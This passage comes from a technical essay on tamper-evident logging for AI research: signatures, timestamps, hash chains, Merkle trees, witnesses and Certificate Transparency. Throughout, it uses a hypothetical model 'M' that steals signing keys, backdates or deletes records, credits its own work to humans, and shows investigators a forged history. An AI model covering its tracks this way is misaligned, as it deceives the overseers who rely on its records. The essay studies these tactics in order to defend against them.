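But Fulcio treats a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so anyone who can get the token can get a certificate. The TanStack attackers had a valid token. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that a compromised account could lead to unauthorised certificates. Sigstore relies on people checking public logs to detect them.

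A workload identity also reveals little about what the workload did. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". If M can request tokens from inside its container, it can sign any claim under its own session's identity. The certificate will correctly show where the claim came from, so M can't pass it off as the evaluation team's.

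Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. When several agents share a key, a signature cannot show which of them used it.

### Signing the model itself

A workload identity may not identify the model either, because an operator can replace the model inside a container and keep the same identity. The Model Signing project from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, can help. Its software computes digests of a model's files, such as its weights and configuration, and signs the list of digests. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that they have the files the publisher signed.

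Model Signing covers a model's files, not what the model writes, so M's files would carry the same signature whether M later wrote an honest grader or a rigged one. The signature is more useful if a serving platform checks it while loading M and then includes the digest of M's weights in every output record. If developers later find that only one version of M was dangerous, investigators can use the digests to separate its outputs from those of other versions.

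### "Made by a human"

Signing human work and treating everything else as suspect can fail, because a model may be able to sign with a person's key. Suppose Ana Ruiz has set Git to sign her commits automatically, and a coding agent runs under her account on her laptop. The agent's commits will then carry her signature too. Even if her key has a passphrase, the agent can often avoid it, because programs that manage keys usually keep them unlocked for a while after she types it.

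An agent can get a human's signature on its work without stealing anything or intending to deceive anyone. Lu and colleagues' agents accidentally made commits under human names, and automatic signing would have added genuine human signatures to them.

Hardware keys help with part of this by keeping the private key inside a small device, where software on the laptop cannot copy it. Many can require a touch for every signature. With SSH, a common remote-login program, each signature from a supported security key also includes a flag that shows whether someone touched the key. An agent working while Ana sleeps could not produce a signature that records a touch.

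The protection is weaker during the day, because most of these keys have no screen and Ana cannot see what she is signing. An agent on her laptop could wait until she makes a commit and send its own signing request first. The key would blink as usual, and she would touch it. Her commit might then need a second touch, which she could easily mistake for a glitch. Some keys also have a setting that accepts more requests for several seconds after a touch.

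Ana could avoid most of this by reviewing and signing commits on a second computer that no agent can use. But she could still sign code that Claude wrote, either because she had reviewed and accepted it or because she had forgotten where it came from. Her signature would show that she approved the commit. That is useful to record, and projects should probably word it as "a person approved this" instead of "made by a human".

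### Dates and deleted records

A signature does not prove when it was made. Whoever writes record 3's statement can put any time in it. If M had the key, it could sign a new record today with a date before the trust cutoff, and the signature would be valid.

To rule this out, the project needs a clock that M does not control. NovaFabric uses trusted timestamps that follow the internet standard RFC 3161. The recorder sends a digest of the signed record to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. This proves that the record existed by that time, if the authority is honest and its clock is right.

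M could not get an honest authority to issue a timestamp for last month, so it could not backdate a record this way. It could still write a file in June and wait until September to have the record stamped, because a timestamp shows only that the record existed by the stamped time.

Outside timestamps are especially important after a key is stolen. Suppose M stole the recorder's key on 10 September. Without timestamps, investigators would have to doubt every record signed with that key, including those dated August, because M could have backdated them. If the August records had been stamped in August, M could not have used the stolen key to make them. Sigstore also needs outside timestamps, because its certificates expire after 10 minutes and someone checking a signature a year later needs evidence that the signer used the key within that time.

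Signatures and timestamps cannot reveal that a record is missing. If M deleted record 6 along with its signature, the other nine signatures would remain valid. A rule that rejects artifacts without attestations would catch both the test prompts and filter.py, but investigators could not tell from the rejections that the prompts' record had been deleted and that filter.py had never had one.

Without the key, M could not renumber the remaining records to close the gap at 6. But if M deleted record 10 and the French translation it describes, there would be no gap. Records 1 to 9 would still have valid signatures and consecutive numbers, and nothing in them would show that a tenth had existed.

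## How does an append-only log expose a rewritten history?

In an append-only log, people may add records at the end but may not change or remove earlier ones. The storage doesn't have to enforce this rule. Each new digest depends on every record so far, so anyone who kept an old digest can check whether the log still begins with the same records. Signatures on separate records don't allow that check, which is why M could delete record 10 and leave nine records that looked complete.

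### Linked timestamps and hash chains

Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta described the basic idea in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted people to be able to prove when they had written something, even if the timestamping service was dishonest. A service that signs only a digest and a date can sign a false date, so they linked the timestamps together. Each timestamp includes a digest of the previous one's link data, and the service later tells each client who received the next timestamp.

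If someone bribed the service in June to date an invention to March, the service would have to insert the new timestamp between two existing ones from March. But the client who received the later of those two already has a copy of it, and that copy points to the earlier one, not the new one.

Haber and Stornetta recognised that the service could still forge an entire chain, long enough that a challenger would give up checking it. Their company, Surety, later printed a digest of its records every week in the *New York Times*, and could not alter the copies that people had already bought.

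In a hash chain of provenance records, each record contains the digest of the complete record before it. If M changed the maker in record 3 to "Human", it would have to update the digests in records 4 to 10 in turn, just as editing an old Git commit means replacing all the later ones. An ordinary laptop could update the digests in a million short records in seconds.

Every link would then match, and an investigator with only the new file couldn't detect the change. Removing records from the end is even easier, because no later record points to them. The chain only helps if someone copied one of its digests somewhere M couldn't reach.

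### A current format for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained format for AI agent logs. It is an individual submission with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Its first version was due to expire on 29 September 2026.

The format links records with this formula:

```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
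```

JCS is a set of rules for writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same bytes. Without it, two programs that listed a record's fields in different orders would get different digests. Anyone checking a log recomputes every link and must flag the log as tampered with if any link doesn't match.

An agent that can write to its own log file could recompute the links too. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who can modify all later records can insert one unnoticed. Signatures are optional, and the agent makes them with its own private key, so it could sign the rewritten records. The format forbids backdating, but the only check is that timestamps never decrease.

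Each session should end with a closing record that contains a digest of all the links. Sharif recommends storing this digest in a separate append-only system but doesn't require it. A project that distrusts its agents should probably make this mandatory, because without an outside copy an agent can rewrite everything.

Even an outside copy wouldn't reveal one kind of deletion. Privacy law can oblige a company to delete a record, and the format then requires a "tombstone" in its place, which keeps the record's identifier and timestamp and gives a reason for the deletion. The tombstone also stores the original record's digest, so anyone checking the chain can accept the mismatch with the next record. An agent could replace an incriminating record with a tombstone that cites data protection. The later links wouldn't change, so neither would the session's digest. Investigators would see that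 a record was missing but not what it had contained, and the format doesn't require a signature from whoever approved the deletion.

### Keys that the recorder destroys

A machine that writes and authenticates its own log normally keeps the key needed to forge old entries. Two papers address this by having the machine destroy each key after use: *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) and *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998).

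Schneier and Kelsey's scheme uses a message authentication code, or MAC. This is a short check value that someone computes from a message and a secret key, and only people with the same key can verify it. The logging machine shares its first key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, leaving out the encryption that the scheme also includes, it computes:

```
Y(j)   = H(Y(j-1), entry j)           link in the hash chain
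Z(j)   = MAC(A(j), Y(j))              check value for entry j
A(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A(j))    key for the next entry
```

It then erases A(*j*). Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the current key doesn't reveal earlier ones. The trusted machine still has the first key and can compute all the others from it.

If the invented log used this scheme, M would find only the key for record 8 when it gained access after record 7. Changing the maker in record 3 would require a new check value, which M could not compute without that record's key. M could write anything in records 8, 9 and 10, because it could compute their keys. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the attacker takes over.

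The protection also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. An attacker who gains access before the machine replaces a key can forge the entry that used it. A backup or saved copy of the machine's memory could also contain old keys.

Records are protected only if they were written before M could first reach the key. M may have begun to misbehave long before then, but investigators can still rely on those records as evidence of what the recorder wrote. If M had been running the recorder since record 1, no records would be protected.

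Schneier and Kelsey also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine doesn't need these protections, since it can send each entry there immediately. Research clusters usually have such a connection, so destroying keys mainly protects entries still waiting for upload.

### The truncation problem

M could still delete records 6 and 7 along with their check values. The log would then end at record 5, and all five remaining check values would be valid. M couldn't write a replacement for record 6 because the machine had erased the key for it, but someone reading the log couldn't tell whether later records had been deleted or had never been written.

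In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik call deleting entries from the end of a log a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an intruder wants to remove the entries from just before the break-in. The trusted machine will notice only if it knows how many entries there should be. The logging machine could write an entry at regular intervals so that a missing one would look suspicious, but they consider this wasteful, since most logs record events whenever they happen.

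Their own solution is to keep one combined check value for the whole log. The machine folds each new record's check value into the combined value, then erases the individual one. To cut off records 6 and 7, M would have to remove their check values from the combined value, which is infeasible without the old keys. However, nobody can check a single record without checking the whole log.

Ma and Tsudik also found that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme can temporarily lead a reader to accept an altered log. In that scheme, someone reading the log on the untrusted machine sends only the last link and the last check value to the trusted machine. M could change record 3, recompute the links after it, and add a record 8 with a valid check value. The trusted machine would confirm record 8, and the reader would believe the other records too, including the altered one. The trusted machine would detect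 the change only when it received the full log and checked every value.

The checkpoints in the invented log guard against truncation more simply, because each one includes the log's size as well as its digest. A log cut to five records cannot match a checkpoint for seven. But the outside parties have signed nothing since record 7, so M could still drop record 10 without contradicting any checkpoint.

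### From a chain to a tree

A hash chain would be enough for this purpose if the outside parties kept its latest digest and size, but checking a long chain can take a lot of data. A checker needs every link between an old digest and a new one, or between a single record and the latest digest. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that proving a randomly chosen event is in a chain of 80 million would take about 800 MB, compared with the 3 KB or so they needed with a tree.

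They also wanted to drop an assumption behind schemes like Schneier and Kelsey's, that the logging machine is honest until someone breaks into it. Their design never requires anyone to trust the log's operator, as long as someone honest checks the operator's work. This makes it suitable for a model that may have been untrustworthy from the start.

The tree is a Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Certificate Transparency, a system for logging website certificates, gives exact rules for building one in two specifications, RFC 6962 (2013) and its intended successor RFC 9162 (2021). There are two formulas, one for a record and one for a pair of digests:

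```
leaf(record)      = SHA-256(0x00 || record)
node(left, right) = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)
```

The symbol || means the bytes are joined end to end. RFC 9162 uses the same formulas but allows hash functions other than SHA-256. The first byte shows whether the input is a record or a pair of digests. Without it, someone could present the 64 bytes of two joined digests as a record, and that record would have the same digest as the real node.

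To build a tree for *n* records, the log's software puts the first *k* on the left, where *k* is the largest power of two smaller than *n*, and the rest on the right. It then splits each side by the same rule. Seven records split into four and three, and the three split into two and one:

```
                    root7
                 /         \
           n1234             n567
          /     \           /    \
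       n12       n34      n56     h7
      /   \     /   \    /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6
```

Here h3 is the leaf digest of record 3, n34 is the node above h3 and h4, and root7 is the digest that covers all seven records. A checkpoint contains the log's size (7), root7 and a signature. When the log had only three records, its root, root3, was node(n12, h3).

### Proving that record 3 is in the log

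Suppose a researcher has the checkpoint for size 7 and a copy of record 3, and wants to know whether the checkpoint covers that exact record. The log's server sends her an inclusion proof with three digests: h4, n12 and n567. She computes the rest herself:

```
h3    = leaf(record 3)
n34   = node(h3, h4)
n1234 = node(n12, n34)
root  = node(n1234, n567)
```

If the last line equals root7, her copy matches the record that was third in the log when the outside parties signed. She needed 96 bytes for this check and did not have to read the other six records.

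If M had given her a version that lists a person as the maker, h3 and every line after it would be wrong. M could send other values for h4, n12 and n567, but nobody knows a feasible way to find values that would still produce root7.

### Proving that the log only grew

An inclusion proof concerns one checkpoint. The outside parties also need to know that the log with seven records begins with the same three that they signed earlier. For this, the server sends a consistency proof with four digests: h3, h4, n12 and n567. The outside parties use them to compute both roots:

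```
old root = node(n12, h3)
new root = node(node(n12, node(h3, h4)), n567)
```

The old root must equal root3, which they kept, and the new root must equal the one in the checkpoint that the server has now sent them to sign. Both calculations use the same n12 and h3, which together cover records 1, 2 and 3.

In the original story, M received its credentials after the outside parties had signed at size 7. If it rewrote record 3 then, anyone could recompute the root of the first seven records and see that it differed from the signed one. Suppose instead that M got in a little earlier, after record 6, and changed the maker before the outside parties signed again. M recomputes h3, n34, n1234 and the root, so that its new tree is internally correct. It then has to produce a consistency proof, and must choose which h3 to send:

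| h3 in M's proof | Old root | New root |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the original record | Matches root3 | Does not match M's new root |
| Digest of the rewritten record | Does not match root3 | Matches M's new root |

No other value would help M, unless it could find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. The outside parties would refuse to sign and would know that something in the first three records had changed. The failed proof would not show which record had changed or what it used to contain. To find out, investigators would need an older copy of the records.

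The checkpoint at size 7 does not cover records 8, 9 and 10. M could write record 9, change it an hour later and rebuild the tree, and the new tree would still be consistent with that checkpoint. M can therefore revise its new records until outsiders hold the next checkpoint. A project that gets a countersignature every minute gives M much less time to do this than one that gets a countersignature every month.

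A tree doesn't help if all its digests stay on a machine the attacker controls. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that records the actions of AI agents on personal computers and uses the same leaf formula. Zhang acknowledges that someone with administrator rights could stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export its roots but doesn't yet compare them with outside copies. It protects the log well against an agent with ordinary permissions but would do little against one that had taken over the computer. Even outside copies could fail if the server showed different histories to different people.

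### How large are the proofs?

Doubling the number of records adds about one digest to an inclusion proof. At 32 bytes per digest, the largest proofs for different logs are:

| Records in the log | Digests | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 |
| 80,000,000 | 27 | 864 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 |

Zhang's measurement for 10,000 entries was also 448 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest than the longest inclusion proof for the larger log.

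To test a full logging system, Crosby and Wallach collected four million events from 13 of their department's servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. Their prototype logged 1,750 events a second on one core of a desktop processor from that time. It spent 83% of its processing time on signatures, and they estimate that it could log 10,500 events a second if another machine did the signing. At the slower rate, logging the 1,601 methods from Chen and colleagues' alignment study would have taken about a second.

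Their inclusion proofs averaged 3,100 bytes, more than the 864 in the table, partly because each node carried 20 bytes of search labels next to its 20-byte SHA-1 digest, and partly because each proof also covered the path to the newest event. Consistency proofs ranged from about 1,200 bytes for checkpoints two events apart to 2,500 bytes for those two million events apart.

Looking up old events was the slowest operation. The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events spread across the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. Investigators checking years of records would face the slower rate, though modern solid-state drives would make it much faster. The tree also took up 13.6 GB, almost as much as the 14.0 GB of events.

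### Finding every record by M

Investigators will often want all of M's records, but inclusion proofs cannot show that the server left none out. Crosby and Wallach use the search labels for this. Each leaf gets a label, such as its maker, and each node's label combines the labels below it. The labels are hashed into the digests above them, so changing a label changes the root.

In the seven-record tree, n12 would have the label "Human", while n34 and n56 would have "Human, M". If an investigator asked for every record by M, the server would return records 3 and 6, along with the digests and labels of the parts it skipped (n12, h4, h5 and h7). She would check that none of the skipped parts' labels included M and that the records, digests and labels together produced root7.

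A label is only as accurate as its record, so a record that named a false maker from the start would be missing from the results. The log's designers also have to choose the labels before creating the tree, because they can't add new ones later. Certificate Transparency's trees have no such labels.

Labels also allow a stricter kind of deletion than Sharif's tombstones. The operator can delete part of the log but keep that part's digest and label, which prove that it contained nothing from a category the project had promised to keep. In one test, Crosby and Wallach deleted about 98% of the log, keeping only the events from a single server. If the invented project had promised to keep every record by M, nobody could delete record 3 and still produce a valid proof.

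### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the best-known use of these proofs. A secure website presents browsers with a certificate from one of many certificate authorities, and any authority can issue a certificate for almost any site. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's domains, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google's engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that site owners could find false certificates in public logs.

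The system separates several jobs that a research log would also need:

| Role | Certificate Transparency | Research log |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Certificate authority | Recorder |
| Log operator | Company such as Google or Cloudflare | Team whose systems M cannot reach |
| User of the entry | Web browser | Researcher who reuses an artifact |
| Monitor | Site owner looking for unexpected certificates | Person looking for records that wrongly use their name |
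| Auditor | Software that checks inclusion and consistency | Outside party with old checkpoints |

The log operator doesn't decide whether a certificate is genuine, so a false one can enter the log. But its entry is then public, and the operator can't quietly remove it. The same would be true if M recorded a person as the author of its backup script. Ana Ruiz might find the false record and object, as long as she or someone else was reading the log.

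Under RFC 6962, a log operator can return a signed promise, called a signed certificate timestamp, to add a certificate to the tree later. The operator must add the certificate within the log's maximum merge delay, traditionally 24 hours. The delay gives operators of large logs time to settle the order of entries across many servers, while websites can start using their certificates at once. Chrome and Safari require promises from at least two logs before they accept a new public certificate.

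Until the operator adds the entry, nobody can get an inclusion proof for it. If the entry is still missing after the deadline, the signed promise is evidence that the operator broke the rules, but only if someone saved it. If M had submitted a record and later wanted it gone, M would have no reason to save the promise.

A research project can avoid this by not using an artifact until the recorder has obtained an inclusion proof for the artifact's record and stored the proof with the artifact. Waiting a few seconds would matter little for an evaluation that runs for hours.

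### Rekor and tile-based logs

Rekor, the public log where Sigstore stores signatures and certificates, uses the same design. A typical entry also contains the artifact's digest but not the artifact itself, so a project still needs its own backups. Anyone can read the signer's identity in the certificates, so a company with confidential research might prefer to run its own copy of the software.

Sigstore released Rekor version 2 for general use in October 2025 and kept version 1 running alongside it at launch. In version 1, a server with a database computed each proof on request. Version 2 stores the tree as tiles, small files that each hold up to 256 neighbouring digests from one level of the tree. The user's software downloads the tiles it needs and assembles the proof itself.

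This works because most of a Merkle tree never changes. Once the first four records are in the log, n1234 is final, however many records follow. Crosby and Wallach had already noticed that such digests could be written directly to write-once storage. With tiles, an operator can use ordinary file storage, and anyone can keep a copy of the files. For a log of a million records, a proof takes about three tiles, totaling up to 24 KB instead of 640 bytes, but the user's software can keep the tiles and reuse them for other proofs.

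Certificate Transparency is moving the same way. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, announced in 2025 that it would close its older logs in early 2026 and keep running tile-based ones. These logs normally add a certificate to the tree before returning the signed promise, which removes most of the old delay.

Rekor version 2 also waits until an entry is in the tree before returning an inclusion proof with a checkpoint. It no longer supplies timestamps, so users get them from a separate timestamp authority. It accepts only two types of entry, one for ordinary signatures and one for signed statements such as in-toto attestations. For a signed statement, it keeps the digest and signatures but not the text. If a project logged record 8 this way, the list of inputs would exist only in the project's own copy of the statement. Anyone with that copy could check that it was the original,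 but if M had deleted every copy, investigators could not use the log to learn which prompts and grader went into the evaluation.

Version 2 also dropped the search function for looking up entries by artifact digest or signer. To find everything that M's sessions signed, investigators would have to read the whole log or get help from someone who had already been reading it.

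## Who must check the log?

A log's proofs help only if people outside M's reach keep old checkpoints and check new ones against them. Readers also have to compare their checkpoints with one another's, because a dishonest server can show two people different logs that are each append-only.

### Two versions of record 6

Record 6 lists M as the maker of the test prompts. Suppose that after record 7, M takes control of the server that hands out the log and of the key that signs its checkpoints. The staff have already seen the original record, so M keeps showing it to them. When investigators arrive, M gives them a copy in which the maker is "Human". This is a split view, and M has to maintain a separate tree for each group:

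```
Staff (maker: M)
  h6    = leaf(original record 6)
  root7 = node(n1234, node(node(h5, h6), h7))

Investigators (maker: Human)
  x6    = leaf(altered record 6)
  fake7 = node(n1234, node(node(h5, x6), h7))
```

If both groups ask for proof that record 6 is in the log, they receive the same digests, h5, h7 and n1234. Each group then computes a root that matches the checkpoint M gave it. When M adds records 8, 9 and 10 to both trees, the consistency proofs also pass, because each group has seen only its own tree.

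A single comparison would expose the fraud. The two groups would have checkpoints for the same size with different roots, both signed with the log's key, and the pair would show anyone that someone had signed two histories. Every root from size 6 onwards depends on record 6, so M can't merge the trees later and has to keep the groups from comparing checkpoints for as long as the log exists.

The outside parties' checkpoint for size 7 would also reveal the change, because it contains root7. But the investigators would have to know the checkpoint exists and get it directly from the outside parties.

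M could do much of this without controlling the server. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out that someone who steals a log's key can show a false log to chosen victims without the real operator noticing. They write that on the web, the keys of one certificate authority and two log servers would be enough to defeat Certificate Transparency.

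### Exchanging checkpoints

The simplest remedy is gossip, in which readers pass checkpoints to each other. An investigator could read the log's size and the 64 characters of its root to a staff member over the phone. If the sizes differed, they could ask the server for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints, which M could not produce.

They should avoid the company's own email or chat for this, because a model that can alter messages there could swap one root for the other. Syta and colleagues describe a similar problem on the web, where an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block the exchange indefinitely. They also object that gossip exposes a false certificate only after a browser has accepted it. Delay matters less for research records, because investigators who discover a split view after a day have probably lost only a day's work.

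Gossip also needs people to keep doing it. Certificate Transparency's designers called for gossip but left the mechanism for later, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes.

### Witnesses and thresholds

A witness is an independent party that checks that a new checkpoint extends the last one it saw, then countersigns the new one. Readers refuse any checkpoint without enough countersignatures. They can check the countersignatures offline before relying on a record, so cutting their connection doesn't help an attacker.

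How many countersignatures are enough depends on how many witnesses M might control. Say there are *n* witnesses, readers require *k* countersignatures, and up to *f* witnesses are dishonest. For a split view, M needs *k* countersignatures on each of two conflicting checkpoints, or 2*k* in total. An honest witness will countersign at most one of the two, while a dishonest one will countersign both. M can therefore collect at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f*, and a split view is impossible if:

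```
2k > n + f
```

Dishonest witnesses could also halt the log by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the honest witnesses must be able to supply enough signatures on their own, so *k* can be at most *n* − *f*. Both conditions can hold only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Syta and colleagues give the same limit. In their example, with more than 3,000 witnesses, a group of up to 1,000 could not create a split view.

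| Countersignatures required | Most dishonest witnesses that still cannot create a split view | Most witnesses that can be offline without halting the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 | 3 |

Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses fails if M controls just one. That witness and the first honest one sign the staff's version, then it and the second honest one sign the investigators' version. Neither honest witness sees anything wrong, but they still hold evidence of the fraud, so it is a good idea for witnesses to publish what they sign. An individual draft submitted to the IETF in 2026 states that a registry of AI agents' records is not a trusted party, and it requires witnesses to publish their countersignatures outside the registry's control.

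Syta and colleagues built a system that combines many witnesses' countersignatures into one signature, typically under 100 bytes. In their tests, 8,192 simulated witnesses took slightly over two seconds on average to sign a statement, with a 200-millisecond round trip between any two of them. Collecting signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A research project would probably have fewer than ten, and could use ordinary signatures. Adding witnesses to an existing log may also take little work. The researchers did so for Google's Certificate Transparency server in less than a week, by changing about 315 lines of code.

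### Witnesses in current agent recorders

NovaFabric's design includes witnesses based on Syta and colleagues' work. Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels this feature experimental. The paper's tampering tests covered a changed field, a removed seal and an altered timestamp, but not a split view, so it is still unclear how well the witnesses work in practice. The paper also lists the witnesses among the parties that users have to trust.

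Halo-record, an open-source recorder for AI agents by Brian Kuan, uses a simpler kind of witness, which regularly stores the number of records in a hash chain and the digest of the latest one. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) explains why the witness is needed with the example of an operator who deletes an embarrassing day's records from the log and recomputes the chain. The shortened chain is valid, but it no longer matches what the witness stored.

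With only those two values, the witness can't tell whether a new digest extends the old one. Someone with the full log has to recompute the digest at each earlier count and compare. If nobody does, M could rewrite the log on Monday and send the witness a digest of the new version on Tuesday, undetected.

The package lets users run a witness themselves, but customers would need a witness they have reason to trust, according to PyPI's *halo-record* page. Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness, which is in early access. The project offers a demonstration in which users delete a line and the report detects the deletion, but this is not a measured evaluation. Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

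### Anchoring in a blockchain

A project can also publish its digests in a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement and that no single company can easily rewrite. All readers can then look up the same digest without choosing witnesses first. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a system for AI agents that works this way. It collects events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each batch and publishes one digest:

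```
R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t-1))
```

Here M(*t*) is the root of batch *t* (unrelated to the model M), and R(*t*−1) is the digest published for the previous batch. A missing batch would break the sequence.

To test the system, Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten split views, each starting at a different point in an artificial log of 10,000 events. Their software detected all ten with the blockchain but none without it, because both versions of the log were valid. The researchers published the original digests and then compared the false version with them, so the design should produce a perfect score. The result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who interferes with the publishing.

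They also estimated prices by publishing 100 digests on a test network and measuring the computation this took. Publishing digests for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, M would have up to 100 seconds to change an event before its batch's digest became public. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds and cost $22.95 on the cheaper network. These prices depend on fees and exchange rates, which change a lot.

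A split view is still possible with a blockchain, because readers need to know which address holds the log's digests. If M gave staff one address and investigators another, each group would find digests that matched its own copy. The groups would have to compare addresses, but only once. Someone also has to notice if the digests stop arriving, because an operator can delay publication.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. If the organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler. Most research projects can choose a few witnesses in advance, so they too may find these options cheaper and simpler.

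### Monitors and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Witnesses can check that a log grows correctly without reading its records. If M had written "Human" in record 6 from the start, every witness would still have countersigned the log. Only a monitor, who reads the records, could object that no person made those prompts.

Certificate Transparency shows how monitoring can fail even when the logs work. Cloudflare runs a public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the addresses of websites. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone misused them. Fina revoked some within minutes, but one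 from May 2025 remained valid for more than three months.

The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, about eighteen months after the first one. This is striking because Cloudflare runs certificate logs itself and also runs a monitor that warns its customers about such certificates. The company lists three failures:

- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numeric addresses.
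- It had not filtered its alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them.
- Because there were so many alerts, it had not turned them on for all its own domains.

Outsiders found the certificates before Cloudflare did. Someone posted about them on Hacker News, a discussion site, on 1 September. Cloudflare then received two reports through its vulnerability programme and misjudged both. It began to investigate on 3 September, after staff saw a message on a public mailing list. Youfu Zhang reported the certificates to a Mozilla mailing list that day and noted that three were still valid.

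Cloudflare says the discovery was lucky. Browsers usually reject certificates that are missing from the logs, but most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service do not, so Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs.

A research project could easily make the same mistakes. If M's false records look like the hundreds that people log every week, a general alert for new records won't help much. It may work better to send each researcher a short weekly list of the records in their name and ask them to confirm it. Someone also needs the authority to act on their answers.

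### When a log fails

DigiCert, another certificate authority, had two different failures in its logs. On 2 May 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, and broke into the infrastructure behind its CT2 log. Rowley (2020) announced the next day, in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, that the attackers had gained access to the key used to sign the log's promises to include certificates. He added that they didn't seem to realise this and were running other services on the infrastructure. DigiCert (2020) decided to deactivate the log.

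According to SecurityWeek, Rowley recommended distrusting everything after 17:00:02 on 2 May, the time of the last checkpoint known to be good. Inclusion in that checkpoint is much better evidence than the date inside a signed promise, because a thief with the key could have backdated the promise. In the invented log, the checkpoint for size 7 serves the same purpose.

The theft did little damage to browser security. Chrome required promises from two different logs, so every certificate that relied on CT2 also had an unaffected promise, as Böck explains in *Private Key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency Log Compromised*. O'Brien writes in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (2020) that Chrome's policy anticipates such failures because Chrome cannot tell accidental misbehaviour from intentional misbehaviour. A laboratory could similarly send each record to two logs on separate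 systems and accept it only with proofs from both.

The 2021 failure appears to have been an accident. A single bit flipped in the digest of one entry in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, probably because of a hardware fault. The log then signed a root based on the wrong digest, so its published entries no longer matched its checkpoint. DigiCert couldn't repair the log because it would have needed an entry that produced exactly that wrong digest, so it had to stop adding entries.

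A research log could fail in the same way, and the mismatch would look like tampering. Investigators could compare the damaged entry with a copy on another machine to see what had changed. Without such a copy, they might wrongly blame M for a fault, or M might pass off a deliberate edit as one.

### Logging secret research

An AI company will not want to publish records that describe unreleased models. It can still use outside witnesses if it logs digests in place of the records:

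```
entry = SHA-256(salt || record)
```

The salt is a random value of fixed length, say 32 bytes, which the company generates for each record and keeps secret. Without a salt, an outsider who knew the format could guess a short record, compute its digest and see whether it matched. The company publishes only its checkpoints and sends the witnesses consistency proofs, which contain nothing but digests.

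Outsiders can still see how many records the log holds. They would learn from the checkpoints for sizes 3 and 7 that the project had logged four artifacts in between. A sudden rise could hint at an upcoming release. The company could add meaningless entries to disguise this.

Witnesses are unaffected, but outside monitors can no longer do their job. If M credited its test prompts to another company's model, that company couldn't find the false record. The laboratory would need its own monitors, or outside auditors who agree to keep its secrets.

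It could later prove what record 8 contained by revealing the record, its salt and an inclusion proof. It could also refuse to reveal record 6, although outsiders would know that something was there. The salts need backups that M can't reach, because if M deleted record 6 and its salt, nobody could interpret the remaining entry.

Agent Flight Recorder uses encryption for a similar purpose. It logs a digest of each event and stores the contents separately, encrypted with a different key for each event. An operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But tool names and event times remain readable in the log. The system derives all the keys for a batch of events from one key, and anyone who gets that key can read every event in the batch.

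### Is write-once storage enough?

Some companies may not need a transparency log. They could send every record to a separate storage account that blocks changes and deletions for a fixed period, and let investigators read the records there. Bindschaedler and colleagues agree that a hash chain with write-once storage is sufficient for internal audits. It is also easier to run than a transparency log, and it preserves the full records.

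The drawback is that everyone still has to trust the company's administrators. An administrator could copy the records into a second account, change record 6 there and give investigators the altered copy as the original. The storage would work as designed in both accounts. M could do the same if it obtained an administrator's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did for one service in July 2026.

Write-once storage is probably enough if a company only wants to know what M did and M has no realistic way to act as an administrator. It is much less convincing to a regulator or another laboratory, because the company may have its own reasons to hide a mistake.

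The company can also use both, keeping the full records in write-once storage and sending a checkpoint to a few outside witnesses every hour. The witnesses then need very little data to make it hard to substitute another version of the records.

### AI witnesses and monitors

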